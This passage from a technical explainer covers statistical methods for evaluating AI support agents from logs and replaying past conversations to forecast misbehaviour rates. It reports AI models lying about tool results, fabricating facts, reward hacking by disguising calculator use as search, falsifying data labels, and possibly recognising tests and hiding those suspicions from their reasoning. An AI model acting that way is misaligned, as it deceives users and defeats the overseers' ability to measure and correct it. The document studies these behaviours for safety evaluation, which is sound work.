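| Self-normalised | 88% | 2.7 points | A little bias in small samples |
| Clipped at 5 | 52% | 4.5 points | Accuracy wherever weights exceed 5 |
| Direct method | 79% | 0 with fixed predictions | Any protection against wrong predictions |
| Doubly robust | 88% | 2.8 points | Simplicity, since it needs weights and predictions |

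The *self-normalised* estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

V̂ = Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i

Self-normalising protects the estimate from chance variation in how often the old agent took each action. If the old agent had escalated 110 complaints instead of 100, with the same success rates, the basic estimate would have risen to 96%, while the self-normalised one would have stayed at 88%.

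Zenati and colleagues compared the basic and self-normalised estimators in 2,000 synthetic trials with new policies close to the old one. With the basic estimator, their test wrongly approved 19 policies and missed 24 good ones. With the self-normalised estimator, it wrongly approved none and missed 10. When the new policies were instead close to the best possible one, the test wrongly approved none and missed 67 with the basic estimator, and wrongly approved six and missed one with the self-normalised estimator.

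How much normalising helps depends on how noisy the outcome is compared with its average. *A comparative study of counterfactual estimators* (Nedelec, Le Roux and Perchet, 2017) shows that basic weighting is close to optimal when outcomes are very noisy by this measure. Simple averages for each action work best when outcomes are nearly certain, and self-normalised weighting falls in between. An outcome with a 90% success rate is fairly predictable, so normalising helps a lot. It would help much less if the shop were estimating the rate of a fault that occurs once in a thousand conversations.

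A *clipped* estimator replaces every weight above a limit M with M. Lowering M reduces the variance but increases the bias. In the example, clipping at 5 cuts the weight of every escalation from 9 to 5, and the estimate falls to 52%. The shop would therefore reject a candidate that is probably better than the old agent.

With the *direct method*, the shop trains a model q̂(x, a) to predict an action's outcome from the request, applies it to the actions the candidate would choose, and averages the predictions without weighting the records. Suppose the model correctly predicts 70% success for refunds but predicts 80% for escalations when the true rate is 90%. The estimate is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 79%, which is 9 points too low, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error.

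The *doubly robust* estimator starts from that prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ_i [ Σ_a π\*(a|x_i) q̂(x_i, a) + w_i (y_i − q̂(x_i, a_i)) ]

The model predicted 80 successes from the 100 escalations, but there were 90. Each of the 10 extra successes has a weight of 9, so together they add 90 / 1,000, or 9 percentage points, and bring the estimate back to 88%. This correction fixes wrong predictions if the weights are right. Wrong weights do no harm if the predictions are right, because the prediction errors then average zero. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too, and the correction can't fix predictions about actions that never appear in the log.

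The shop also has to fit the prediction model on different records from the ones that correct it, because the model's errors will look smaller on outcomes it has already fitted than they would on new conversations. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), which replays agents' decisions from restored tool states, requires researchers to freeze the predictor before collecting the outcomes that test it.

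### Why long tasks need so much data

If a task has several steps, the weight of the whole trajectory is the product of the weights at each step. Suppose a task has five independent choices, each with the same mismatch as before: the old agent takes option A with probability 0.1, and the candidate takes it with probability 0.9. One choice increases the variance by a factor of about 8.1, so five increase it by

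8.11⁵ ≈ 35,000

At that rate, a week's 100,000 conversations would be worth about three direct observations of the candidate.

The old agent rarely follows the candidate's usual path. The candidate would choose option A at least four times in 92% of its conversations, while the old agent would do so in about one in 2,200 of its own. A log of 1,000 conversations from the old agent would more likely than not contain no such conversation.

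The effective sample size may not reveal this, because the shop can calculate it only from the records it has. A typical log of 1,000 without any of those conversations would have an effective sample size of about 10, just enough to pass the 1% rule. Its average weight would be about 0.08 instead of 1, so the shop should always check the average weight too.

Weighting each result only by the choices that came before it reduces the problem. *Proactive Service Agents* gives this *per-decision* weighting for service agents. If the shop records whether the customer answered the agent's first question, that result needs only the first weight. But whether she complains within 30 days depends on the whole conversation, so that result still needs all five weights.

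Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, proves that a better estimator can't always solve the problem. Jajoo constructs two environments with three actions and at most two hidden states per stage. The old policy covers the actions and states well, but its choices depend on what happened earlier, as an agent's normally do. Estimating the new policy's value to within 1/8 then requires a number of logged episodes proportional to (3/2)^H, where H is the number of steps. That factor is about 3,300 for 20 steps and over 600 million for 50. These cases are deliberately difficult, and real tasks may be easier, but the proof shows that a log can cover individual actions and states well and still contain too little information about whole tasks.

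The shop can collect better data by randomising choices within conversations. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated retail support agent in *Knowing When to Intervene*. Whenever the agent proposed an eligible tool call, they randomly ran it directly or sent it to review first, with equal probability. They could then use the same trajectories to evaluate different rules, such as reviewing every order cancellation. They estimated that review raised task success for several kinds of order handling.

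This randomisation provides overlap, but few trajectories follow any particular rule throughout. With ten random choices between two equally likely options, only one trajectory in 1,024 matches a given rule at every point. Sawarni and colleagues therefore model how much each intervention changes the final outcome, which makes better use of the data but adds assumptions about the form of those effects. Their method evaluates interventions on a single agent. To compare two agents, the shop would have to randomise which agent's proposal takes effect at each step, which would expose real customers to the candidate.

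### When the action is a piece of text

If the shop treats the exact text of a reply as the action, the weight includes a ratio for every token, so weighting even a short reply is like weighting a task with hundreds of steps.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They estimated the quality of five model configurations, using GPT-5's grades as the truth. Stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size from below 1% of the records to more than 80%, but the resulting estimates ordered pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

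The cause was poor coverage. When a configuration differed meaningfully from the logged one, only 19% to 49% of the logged replies fell in the region containing 90% of that configuration's typical replies. Evening out the weights couldn't supply the missing replies. The token probabilities were also unreliable. A copy of the logged configuration should have had an effective sample size of 100%, but the raw figure was 26%.

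Landesberg and Narayan did much better by generating new replies from each configuration and grading them with a judge model calibrated against a small set of GPT-5 grades. This method ranked 94.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 94.1% when they added the old log through a doubly robust estimator. A shadow run already produces the new replies, so the shop has little reason to estimate their quality from the old agent's text. Complaints are harder to estimate because the shop has none about the candidate's replies to calibrate a judge against.

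Agents that act over several turns have the same problem with weights. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on question answering, online shopping, and text-based science and household tasks, where the trajectory weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. It scores each method on how well it ranked policies, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. Basic weighting averaged −0.61, doubly robust estimation −0.15, and self-normalised weighting 0.48, though some of the last method's successes happened only because of rounding.

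The study's own method averaged 0.82. It learns from old trajectories how the environment responds, then lets the new agent act in that learned environment. This avoids the weights, but the shop would have to rely on simulated results. The test was also easier than the shop's problem. Most of the policies were versions of the same agent that took random actions 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. Ranking those correctly doesn't show that the method could separate two good support agents whose success rates differ by one point. The study also measured only how well the method ranked policies, not how accurately it estimated their values.

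Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, compare replies by meaning instead of exact wording. Their method addresses a weakness of prediction-powered inference, which corrects a judge with human labels. If people have labelled only the old agent's replies, the correction may not suit the candidate's. OTROPE turns each request and reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then gives more weight to labelled replies that resemble the candidate's:

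V̂ = (average judge grade of the candidate's replies) + Σ w_i (human grade_i − judge grade_i)

This requires no token probabilities, and it outperformed the standard methods in the researchers' tests. But relying on similar meaning is risky because, as Liu and colleagues point out, two observations that differ only by a "not" can have nearly the same representation and very different consequences. For the shop, "we have refunded you" and "we have not refunded you" are an example.

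For customer outcomes, it is usually better to weight a few meaningful actions and ignore the wording. Landesberg and Narayan suggest that off-policy evaluation may still work for tool choices, short outputs and near-identical policies. Ozolcer and Bae (2025) tried a small version of this with a health coach in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*. They reduced each turn to two choices: which tool to use and whether to answer briefly or in detail. They had no recorded propensities, so they trained a model to reconstruct them.

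Always using a tool had the highest estimated total reward. But compared with never using one, it lowered both tool success and satisfaction for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. The shop should also check whether a change that raises the average makes service worse for some customers. The study had only seven users and 280 rated turns. Its four groups averaged fewer than two people each, so the group results are little more than anecdotes. Ozolcer and Bae also estimated the value of single turns and made no claim about whole conversations.

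### Logs without propensities

A shop that has never recorded its agent's probabilities can still try the direct method. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) improved this method for advertising at Meta, where auctions and business rules change the system's choices in ways the log doesn't record.

Their method works in four steps:

1. Each candidate chooses an ad for the same past users. In the production experiment, these choices came from a shadow run.
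2. A classifier learns to tell which policy produced each combination of user and ad. If it gives a combination a 60% chance of coming from a candidate and 20% from the old policy, the estimated weight is 3.
3. A model learns to predict clicks from the old log, giving more weight to records that resemble the candidates' choices.
4. The model predicts the clicks for each candidate's choices, and the researchers average them. They can then add a doubly robust correction.

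The weighted prediction model was tested in 350 simulated trials with up to six candidates each. When overlap was low, it picked the best candidate 81% of the time, or 90% with the doubly robust correction, compared with 60% for basic weighting and 67% for an ordinary prediction model.

Real traffic was a harder test. Meta ran five candidates and the old policy in a live A/B test, so the researchers knew each one's actual click rate. The weighted doubly robust version picked the best candidate in 44% of 50 random subsamples, compared with 24% for basic weighting and 20% for guessing. Its estimated click rates were off by about 2% on average, but the candidates were nearly tied. The top two in the weighted model's ranking swapped places in 24 of the 50 subsamples, and Malmir and colleagues concluded that these candidates needed a live test.

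One rule for making that decision uses the *cold-start mass* μ, the share of a candidate's choices that the old policy would have been very unlikely to produce. With unlimited data and accurate models, the loss from picking the wrong candidate is at most twice the largest cold-start mass, if outcomes range from 0 to 1. To keep the loss within 1 percentage point, the shop would need every candidate's cold-start mass to be at most 0.5%. This rule is very cautious. In the simulations with the best overlap, the mass averaged about 12%, which gives a limit of 24 points, but the actual average loss was close to zero.

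The method assumes that the shop can run every candidate on past requests and that an action has the same expected result whichever policy chose it. It still needs overlap. Each policy in the study always makes the same choice for a given user, so the prediction model has to learn from similar users and ads.

For support agents, the result would depend heavily on how much detail the shop uses to describe an action. If the description includes the full reply, the classifier may recognise the candidate by its shorter greeting and find no overlap, even when both agents pay the same refund. If it includes only "refund", the overlap may look complete even though one agent pays the wrong amount.

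A language model could also supply the missing outcomes. In *APRIL*, Limaye (2025) had language models predict clinical results for medical decisions that doctors hadn't made, and added these predictions to an off-policy estimate. The predictions improved the estimate in most cases, but only up to a point. The shop's predictions would be guesses about its customers, so it should first check them on actions whose outcomes it knows.

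### Deciding with a lower bound

A high estimate doesn't justify a release if it might be much too high. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) defines the stricter problem of finding a lower limit that the new policy's true value exceeds with a chosen level of confidence.

Thomas and colleagues introduced several such limits in 2015. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses one of them to decide automatically when to deploy a new policy. It has the form

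lower bound = V̂ − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Here s² is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes, b is the largest value a weighted outcome can take, and δ is the accepted chance of error. For the 1,000 records in the escalation example, s² is about 6.5 and b is 9. With δ = 0.05, the result is

0.88 − 0.22 − 0.08 = 0.58

The estimate is 16 points above the old agent's 72%, but the lower bound is 14 points below it, so the shop shouldn't approve the candidate on this evidence. With 10,000 records in the same proportions, the lower bound would be 80%, and the candidate would pass. If the shop tests 20 candidates on the same log, it should divide δ by 20.

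Long tasks make this bound useless. In the five-choice example, b is 9⁵, or 59,049, so even with 100,000 records the last term alone would subtract about 5 from a success rate that can't exceed 1. Clipping the weights helps. When outcomes are never negative, clipping can only lower the estimate, so a lower bound remains valid, although it may be too low to justify approving any update.

*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) compares its bound with an earlier one by Thomas and colleagues that uses clipped weights. The newer bound is tighter, but it assumes that the true value function belongs to a family the researchers chose in advance, and that the task continues indefinitely. Both assumptions are hard to defend for a refund conversation that ends after six steps.

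The shop can accept only some of the candidate's changes. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes a method that changes the old policy only where there is enough data. It counts how often each action appears in each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy takes that action with exactly the old probability. The remaining probability goes to the action with the best estimated value among those with enough records.

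Suppose that in 1,000 conversations about cracked lamps, the old agent asked for a photograph 900 times, paid an immediate refund 97 times and offered a replacement three times. With a threshold of 10, the new policy would keep offering replacements 0.3% of the time, even if all three had gone well. The other 99.7% of the time, it would choose whichever of the other two actions had produced better results. A variant in the same paper can make a rare action less likely if it seems to perform badly, but never more likely. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the fixed threshold with limits that allow larger changes where estimates from the data are more certain.

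The 2017 method comes with a proof that, with high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the old one. A higher threshold makes this guarantee stronger but leaves less room for improvement.

For a language-model agent, the shop could let the candidate handle only the types of request for which the log has enough examples of its proposed action, and leave the rest to the old agent. But the proof applies to situations that recur often enough to count, and customers rarely word two complaints the same way. The shop would have to group complaints, and if the "cracked lamp" group included both honest customers and people making repeated false claims, the group's average result could still lead the shop to pay the false claims.

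## Forecasting misbehaviour by replaying past conversations

Estimating how customers will react to a candidate is hard, but many faults are visible in the agent's reply. If an agent tells a customer that it has checked the courier's records when it hasn't, the reply is false whatever the customer does next. The shop can forecast how often a candidate will do this by running it on a fair sample of past messages and counting such replies, without using weights or predicted outcomes.

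Williams and colleagues did this with single-turn replays of ChatGPT conversations and compared their counts with what each new model did after deployment. They call the method deployment simulation.

### From a past conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the model in service.
2. Have the candidate write the next reply to each, in conditions as close as possible to the live product.
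3. Run an automated audit over these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count the replies it flags. Their share of all replies is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

The rates are shares of replies, not of conversations. If the shop's agent writes four replies in an average conversation, one forbidden refund per thousand conversations is one in 4,000 replies, or 25 per 100,000.

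The study covered four OpenAI reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, some 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The researchers excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and some other traffic, so the rates describe only what remained. For GPT-5.4, they forecast rates for 20 categories. Eleven were mostly kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine were misaligned behaviours, such as inventing a tool's results.

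GPT-5 did the grading both before and after release, so some of its biases should cancel. But the graders for misaligned behaviour also read the model's reasoning. For example, a reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. If a later model stopped indicating this in its reasoning, the forecast and the measured rate would both fall, and the forecast would still look accurate. OpenAI lists this reliance on readable reasoning among the method's limits.

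### Predicting which faults will become more common

The researchers first checked whether the simulation could predict if a fault would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. That test covers nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases.

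In 13 of the 27, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the difficult prompts. Across all the tracked categories, including misaligned behaviour, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of changes this large.

The comparison covers only 13 cases, nine of them from releases that the researchers studied in retrospect. In five of the 13, only the simulation was right, and the reverse never happened. If the two methods were equally good, a five-to-nothing split in either direction would occur by chance about one time in 16. Three of the five cases concerned extremism, where every model had passed all the difficult prompts, so that test predicted no change. The simulation got all three right, but on very little evidence. For GPT-5.4, it predicted a rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000,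 a difference of about one reply in a sample of 200,000.

For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times, so neither did much better than a coin toss.

Results on difficult prompts can be misleading because the prompts come from conversations in which earlier models failed. A new model may do better on those conversations without improving elsewhere. GPT-5.2 failed 7.7% of the difficult prompts about non-violent crime and GPT-5.4 failed none, yet the real rate of such failures fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

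### Predicting how common they will be

Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts the same as a rise from 10 to 100. Even a method that only gets the categories in roughly the right order will score well on this measure, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

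The researchers had set themselves a stricter test, which was to beat the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the last model. They scored each forecast p by

L(p) = −(1/N) × [K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

where N is the number of real replies and K the number the grader flagged. A lower score is better, and on average the true rate gets the lowest score.

The simulation failed this test. It scored better than the old rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows some of its best and worst results, in replies per 100,000.

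| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A few categories largely decide the overall result, because large errors about common faults count most. The simulation did much better than the old rates on lying about tools, and worse by about as much on fabricated facts. It would have beaten the old rates overall if fabricated facts were left out, and lost by a wide margin if lying about tools were left out. The test therefore gives no good evidence that the simulation is better or worse than the old rates.

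The simulation did better where the real rate had changed a lot. It came closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose real rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This makes sense, because the old rate was measured in real service and the replay adds errors of its own. An operator can't know before release which categories will change.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% and 54% figures but left out the comparison with the previous model's rates. That comparison matters more to an operator, because the old rates are already in its logs.

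### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as though it had run a search. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to do whatever scores well in training instead of what its designers intended.

The fault appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran their audit on simulated GPT-5.1 replies and concluded that it would have revealed the fault before release. The audit didn't need a test written for the fault or an example of it in the older conversations, because GPT-5.1 produced it when continuing them. This is the best argument for the audit step, but it is only one case, and the fault was fairly common. An audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no other new kinds of fault.

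The researchers badly underestimated how often the fault would occur in GPT-5.4. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They had therefore predicted a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, when the rate in fact tripled. With an error of this size, the shop would expect about five forbidden refunds a week and get a hundred. Williams and colleagues accept that such errors limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

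### When the researchers fixed their forecasts

OpenAI's announcement in June 2026 called the GPT-5.4 forecasts "pre-registered", meaning that the researchers had recorded them in advance. According to the July version of the paper, however, the team registered forecasts twice. It registered the first set on March 6, before the release. After the release, it made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. The categories, measurement period and statistical tests stayed the same, and nobody on the team looked at the real rates until April 21.

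The team therefore couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to the results. But it didn't have these forecasts when the model was released, so they don't show how well the method would have informed the decision to release it.

After seeing the real rates, the researchers found two errors in the baselines. They had miscalculated the rates implied by the difficult prompts, which made that baseline look weaker than it was. They had also entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rate look like a much worse predictor of GPT-5.4's rate of 322.3. The table shows how correcting these errors changed the results. Each figure is the probability that the simulation would show an advantage at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

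| Version | Against the last model's rates | Against the difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of March 6 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of April 20 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The one mistyped number accounts for the change from 0.20 to 0.66. The last figure in the table would normally count as significant, but the researchers don't treat it as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

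### Separating replay faults from changes in traffic

A forecast can fail because the replay doesn't behave like the live product, or because people bring different requests to the new model. To tell these causes apart, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after it was in service.

Let r(5.4) be GPT-5.4's real rate for some fault, r(5.4 → 5.2) its rate when it continues GPT-5.2's conversations, and r(5.4 → 5.4) its rate when it continues its own. The forecast was r(5.4 → 5.2), and its error is the product of two ratios:

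r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first ratio on the right measures the shift in traffic, because its two terms share the same model and replay software and differ only in the source of the conversations. The second measures the faults of the replay, because its two terms share the same model and traffic.

The two errors can offset each other. Suppose the shop forecasts 30 false claims per 100,000 replies about having checked the courier's records, and the real rate is 40. The forecast looks only a little low. But if replaying the candidate on its own conversations gives 20, the replay misses half the cases, and a shift in traffic has hidden much of that error by raising the forecast from 20 to 30.

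For GPT-5.4, the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking, came mainly from the replay. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, a mismatch they have since corrected. This is encouraging because an operator can improve its replay but can't control what people ask.

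The shop can check its replay before a release by running the old agent on that agent's own past conversations. If the replay finds too few faults, the shop could scale the candidate's forecast by multiplying the old agent's real rate by the ratio of the candidate's replay rate to the old agent's. The published figures for harassment show how this might help. The simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real ones were 56.0 and 63.4. Scaling would have raised the GPT-5.4 forecast from 36.5 to about 54. Among the nine categories with enough published figures to try it, scaling moves the forecast clearly closer to the real rate in four and clearly further away in two. It can't help with a fault that only the candidate has, such as the forbidden refunds, because the old agent's rate is zero.

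Traffic also changes while a single model is in service. In the typical category, rates varied more during one model's time in service than they changed from one model to the next, though the largest changes came with new models. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of the variation. The researchers used conversations from December and January to forecast rates in March, and they now think the most recent traffic would have been better.

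Recent traffic can't show how people will use a new capability. If the candidate can book a courier and the old agent couldn't, few customers will have asked for one. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method can handle such jumps in capability.

They were less worried about replaying only one reply at a time. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

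### Whether the model can tell it is in a test

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a forecast inaccurate if the model behaves well only when it suspects a test.

The researchers measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in real conversations, replays of those conversations, and traditional evaluations such as mathematics questions, coding tasks and scenarios designed to elicit deception.

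In the first measurement, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished conversation and decided whether it came from real use or a test. It labelled 5.38% of the real conversations and 98.9% to 100% of the traditional evaluations as tests. OpenAI reports 5.1% for replayed conversations.

For the other two measures, a monitor searched the model's reasoning. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, but in 1.2% and 26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment evaluations. Researchers use the broader term *metagaming* for any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model. This appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.84% to 76% of evaluation runs. On all three measures, the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

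The detector mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of its mistakes on real conversations involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. A model can therefore suspect a test in ordinary use. The forecast goes wrong when the model can tell the replay from ordinary use, not merely when it suspects a test. A model that suspected a test in every conversation might behave the same in both.

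In the experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations, but a candidate continues conversations that another model began. This gives the candidate a clue that GPT-5.2 didn't have, because it might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

Agents may get more clues from their tools. According to a reply below the forum version of the announcement by Williams and colleagues, models tend to mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since they last read it. This seems to happen in both real and simulated work. Such failures also tend to provoke misbehaviour, so a model may be most suspicious in the runs an operator most wants to observe, even if its average rate of suspicion is low.

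### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Evaluation awareness has become a bigger concern with later models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes replaying coding tasks from the company's own staff with simulated tools. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But its reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the original work, which several models had done.

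Astra's rate in the replay was about 13 times the rate in the original traffic, whereas GPT-5.2's rates in replay and real use had been close. Astra may have recognised the simulation, or it may mention tests more often than older models even in real work. Replaying Astra on its own conversations and comparing the result with its real rate would separate the two explanations, as it does for misbehaviour.

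Three of OpenAI's findings ease this concern somewhat. In a realism test like the earlier one on Codex, Sol picked Astra's simulated run as the real one in 42.6% of pairs, not far below the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI considers this figure a better guide to evaluation awareness than the 0.76%, because the original traffic came from a mix of models. Rates of metagaming were almost identical in real and simulated work. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags after OpenAI removed every task in which either model had expressed suspicion.

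The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, finds this unconvincing. He argues that comparing pairs shows only what Sol could detect, and Astra is the more capable model. He suggests having Sol replay its own earlier work and asking Astra to spot the simulated runs. This is a good test, and it would need no real traffic from Astra. Mowshowitz also argues that Astra probably has more suspicions than it writes down, because it is better at keeping things out of its reasoning. If so, removing the runs with written suspicions would still leave runs in which Astra was suspicious.

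Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy, makes the same argument about unwritten suspicions and calls the most important evidence for Astra's good behaviour questionable. It quotes Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra and found that the model voiced awareness of being evaluated in about half of runs at the highest effort setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way, given this awareness and the short testing period.

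Some of the criticism applies more to traditional tests than to replay. In one of OpenAI's tests, models worked on very hard security problems near a planted target they weren't supposed to attack. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs at the highest effort setting, and Astra never did. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher quoted in Transformer, considers such sudden drops to near zero a sign that OpenAI has patched specific behaviours without fixing their cause. Mowshowitz writes that he would have welcomed a drop of up to about 50% to 75% but finds "almost never" frightening, because a model that knew it would get caught would behave the same way. By this standard, the replay result is more believable, since it showed a reduction of about half.

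OpenAI treats the replay as an additional signal about risks from its own staff's use of Astra, not as a direct measure of safety for outside users, whose requests differ. It says replay can't substitute for deliberately trying to provoke failures, because a very rare fault may never appear in the sample.

The trend has continued. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, than in GPT-6 Astra. He expects future versions will always suspect a test unless OpenAI changes course. Two models are too few to establish that, but if he is right, counting the suspicions a model writes down will no longer help an operator judge a forecast. The operator would have to compare the model's behaviour in replay with its behaviour in real service, which is possible only once the model has real users.

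## How much traffic it takes to find rare harms

A replay or shadow run can reveal a fault only if the fault occurs during the run. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing it.

Suppose the shop's candidate very occasionally tells one customer another's home address. This is much rarer than a forbidden refund, but a single leak could do more harm than dozens of refunds. The shop needs to know how many conversations to check before it can trust the candidate.

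### What a clean week shows

If every conversation has the same small chance p of a leak, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit for p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a week of 100,000 conversations with no leaks, the leak rate could still be as high as 3 per 100,000, or about 150 leaks a year. If the shop ran only its 200 test conversations and found no leaks, the rate could be as high as 1.5%, or 1,500 leaks a week.

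*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the shop's check catches only half of all leaks, a week with none detected gives an upper limit of 6 per 100,000 instead of 3.

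The result is an upper limit, not an estimate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in later calculations can mislead. Suppose the old agent has handled 10 million conversations and the candidate 100,000, both without a leak. Their limits are 0.03 and 3 leaks per 100,000 conversations. If the shop multiplies each limit by the cost of a leak, the candidate will look a hundred times as dangerous only because it has handled fewer conversations. The paper recommends starting from what is already known about the rate. The old agent's record is good evidence about a candidate that differs by two sentences of instructions, but much weaker evidence about one built on a new model.

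Finding no cases can be informative when the comparison group has a high rate. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task in which the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. By the rule of three, the rate with the explanation was at most 15 per 100,000, compared with 170 without it, so the explanation almost certainly lowered the rate.

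### Comparing two rare rates

The shop also wants to know whether the candidate leaks more often than the old agent. Suppose the true rates are 1 per 100,000 for the old agent and 2 per 100,000 for the candidate. The shop accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With independent samples, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

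n ≈ 7.85 × 0.00003 / 0.00001² ≈ 2.35 million conversations

The 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. The table applies the formula to other rates. The last column is for a shadow run, where both versions handle all of the shop's traffic. An A/B test that splits the traffic equally would take twice as long.

| Old agent, per 100,000 | Candidate, per 100,000 | Conversations per version | Time at the shop |
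|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 7.85 million | 18 months |
| 1 | 2 | 2.35 million | 24 weeks |
| 1 | 3 | 785,000 | 8 weeks |
| 10 | 20 | 235,000 | 17 days |
| 100 | 200 | 23,500 | 2 days |

Detecting a doubling of the fault rate depends on how many faults the shop sees. It needs about 24 from the old agent and 47 from the candidate, however long they take to occur. For leaks this would take nearly six months, and by then the shop would probably have a newer candidate.

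A paired test could need as few as 790,000 conversations in the best case, where the candidate repeats all of the old agent's leaks and adds an equal number of new ones.

Faults that come in bursts take more traffic to detect. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing service Pinterest estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. The paper includes a calculation of the smallest detectable change between two weekly averages, with a correction for days that resemble each other. If neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.3 and more distant days have none, the variance of a weekly average rises by about half, and the shop would need about 50% more traffic.

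### Faults that nobody has thought of

The shop can count address leaks because it knows to look for them. For unknown faults, Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for an audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic to find it almost certainly. Their threshold was 2.86 per 100,000 replies, and it depends on four numbers:

- The sample contained about 700,000 replies.
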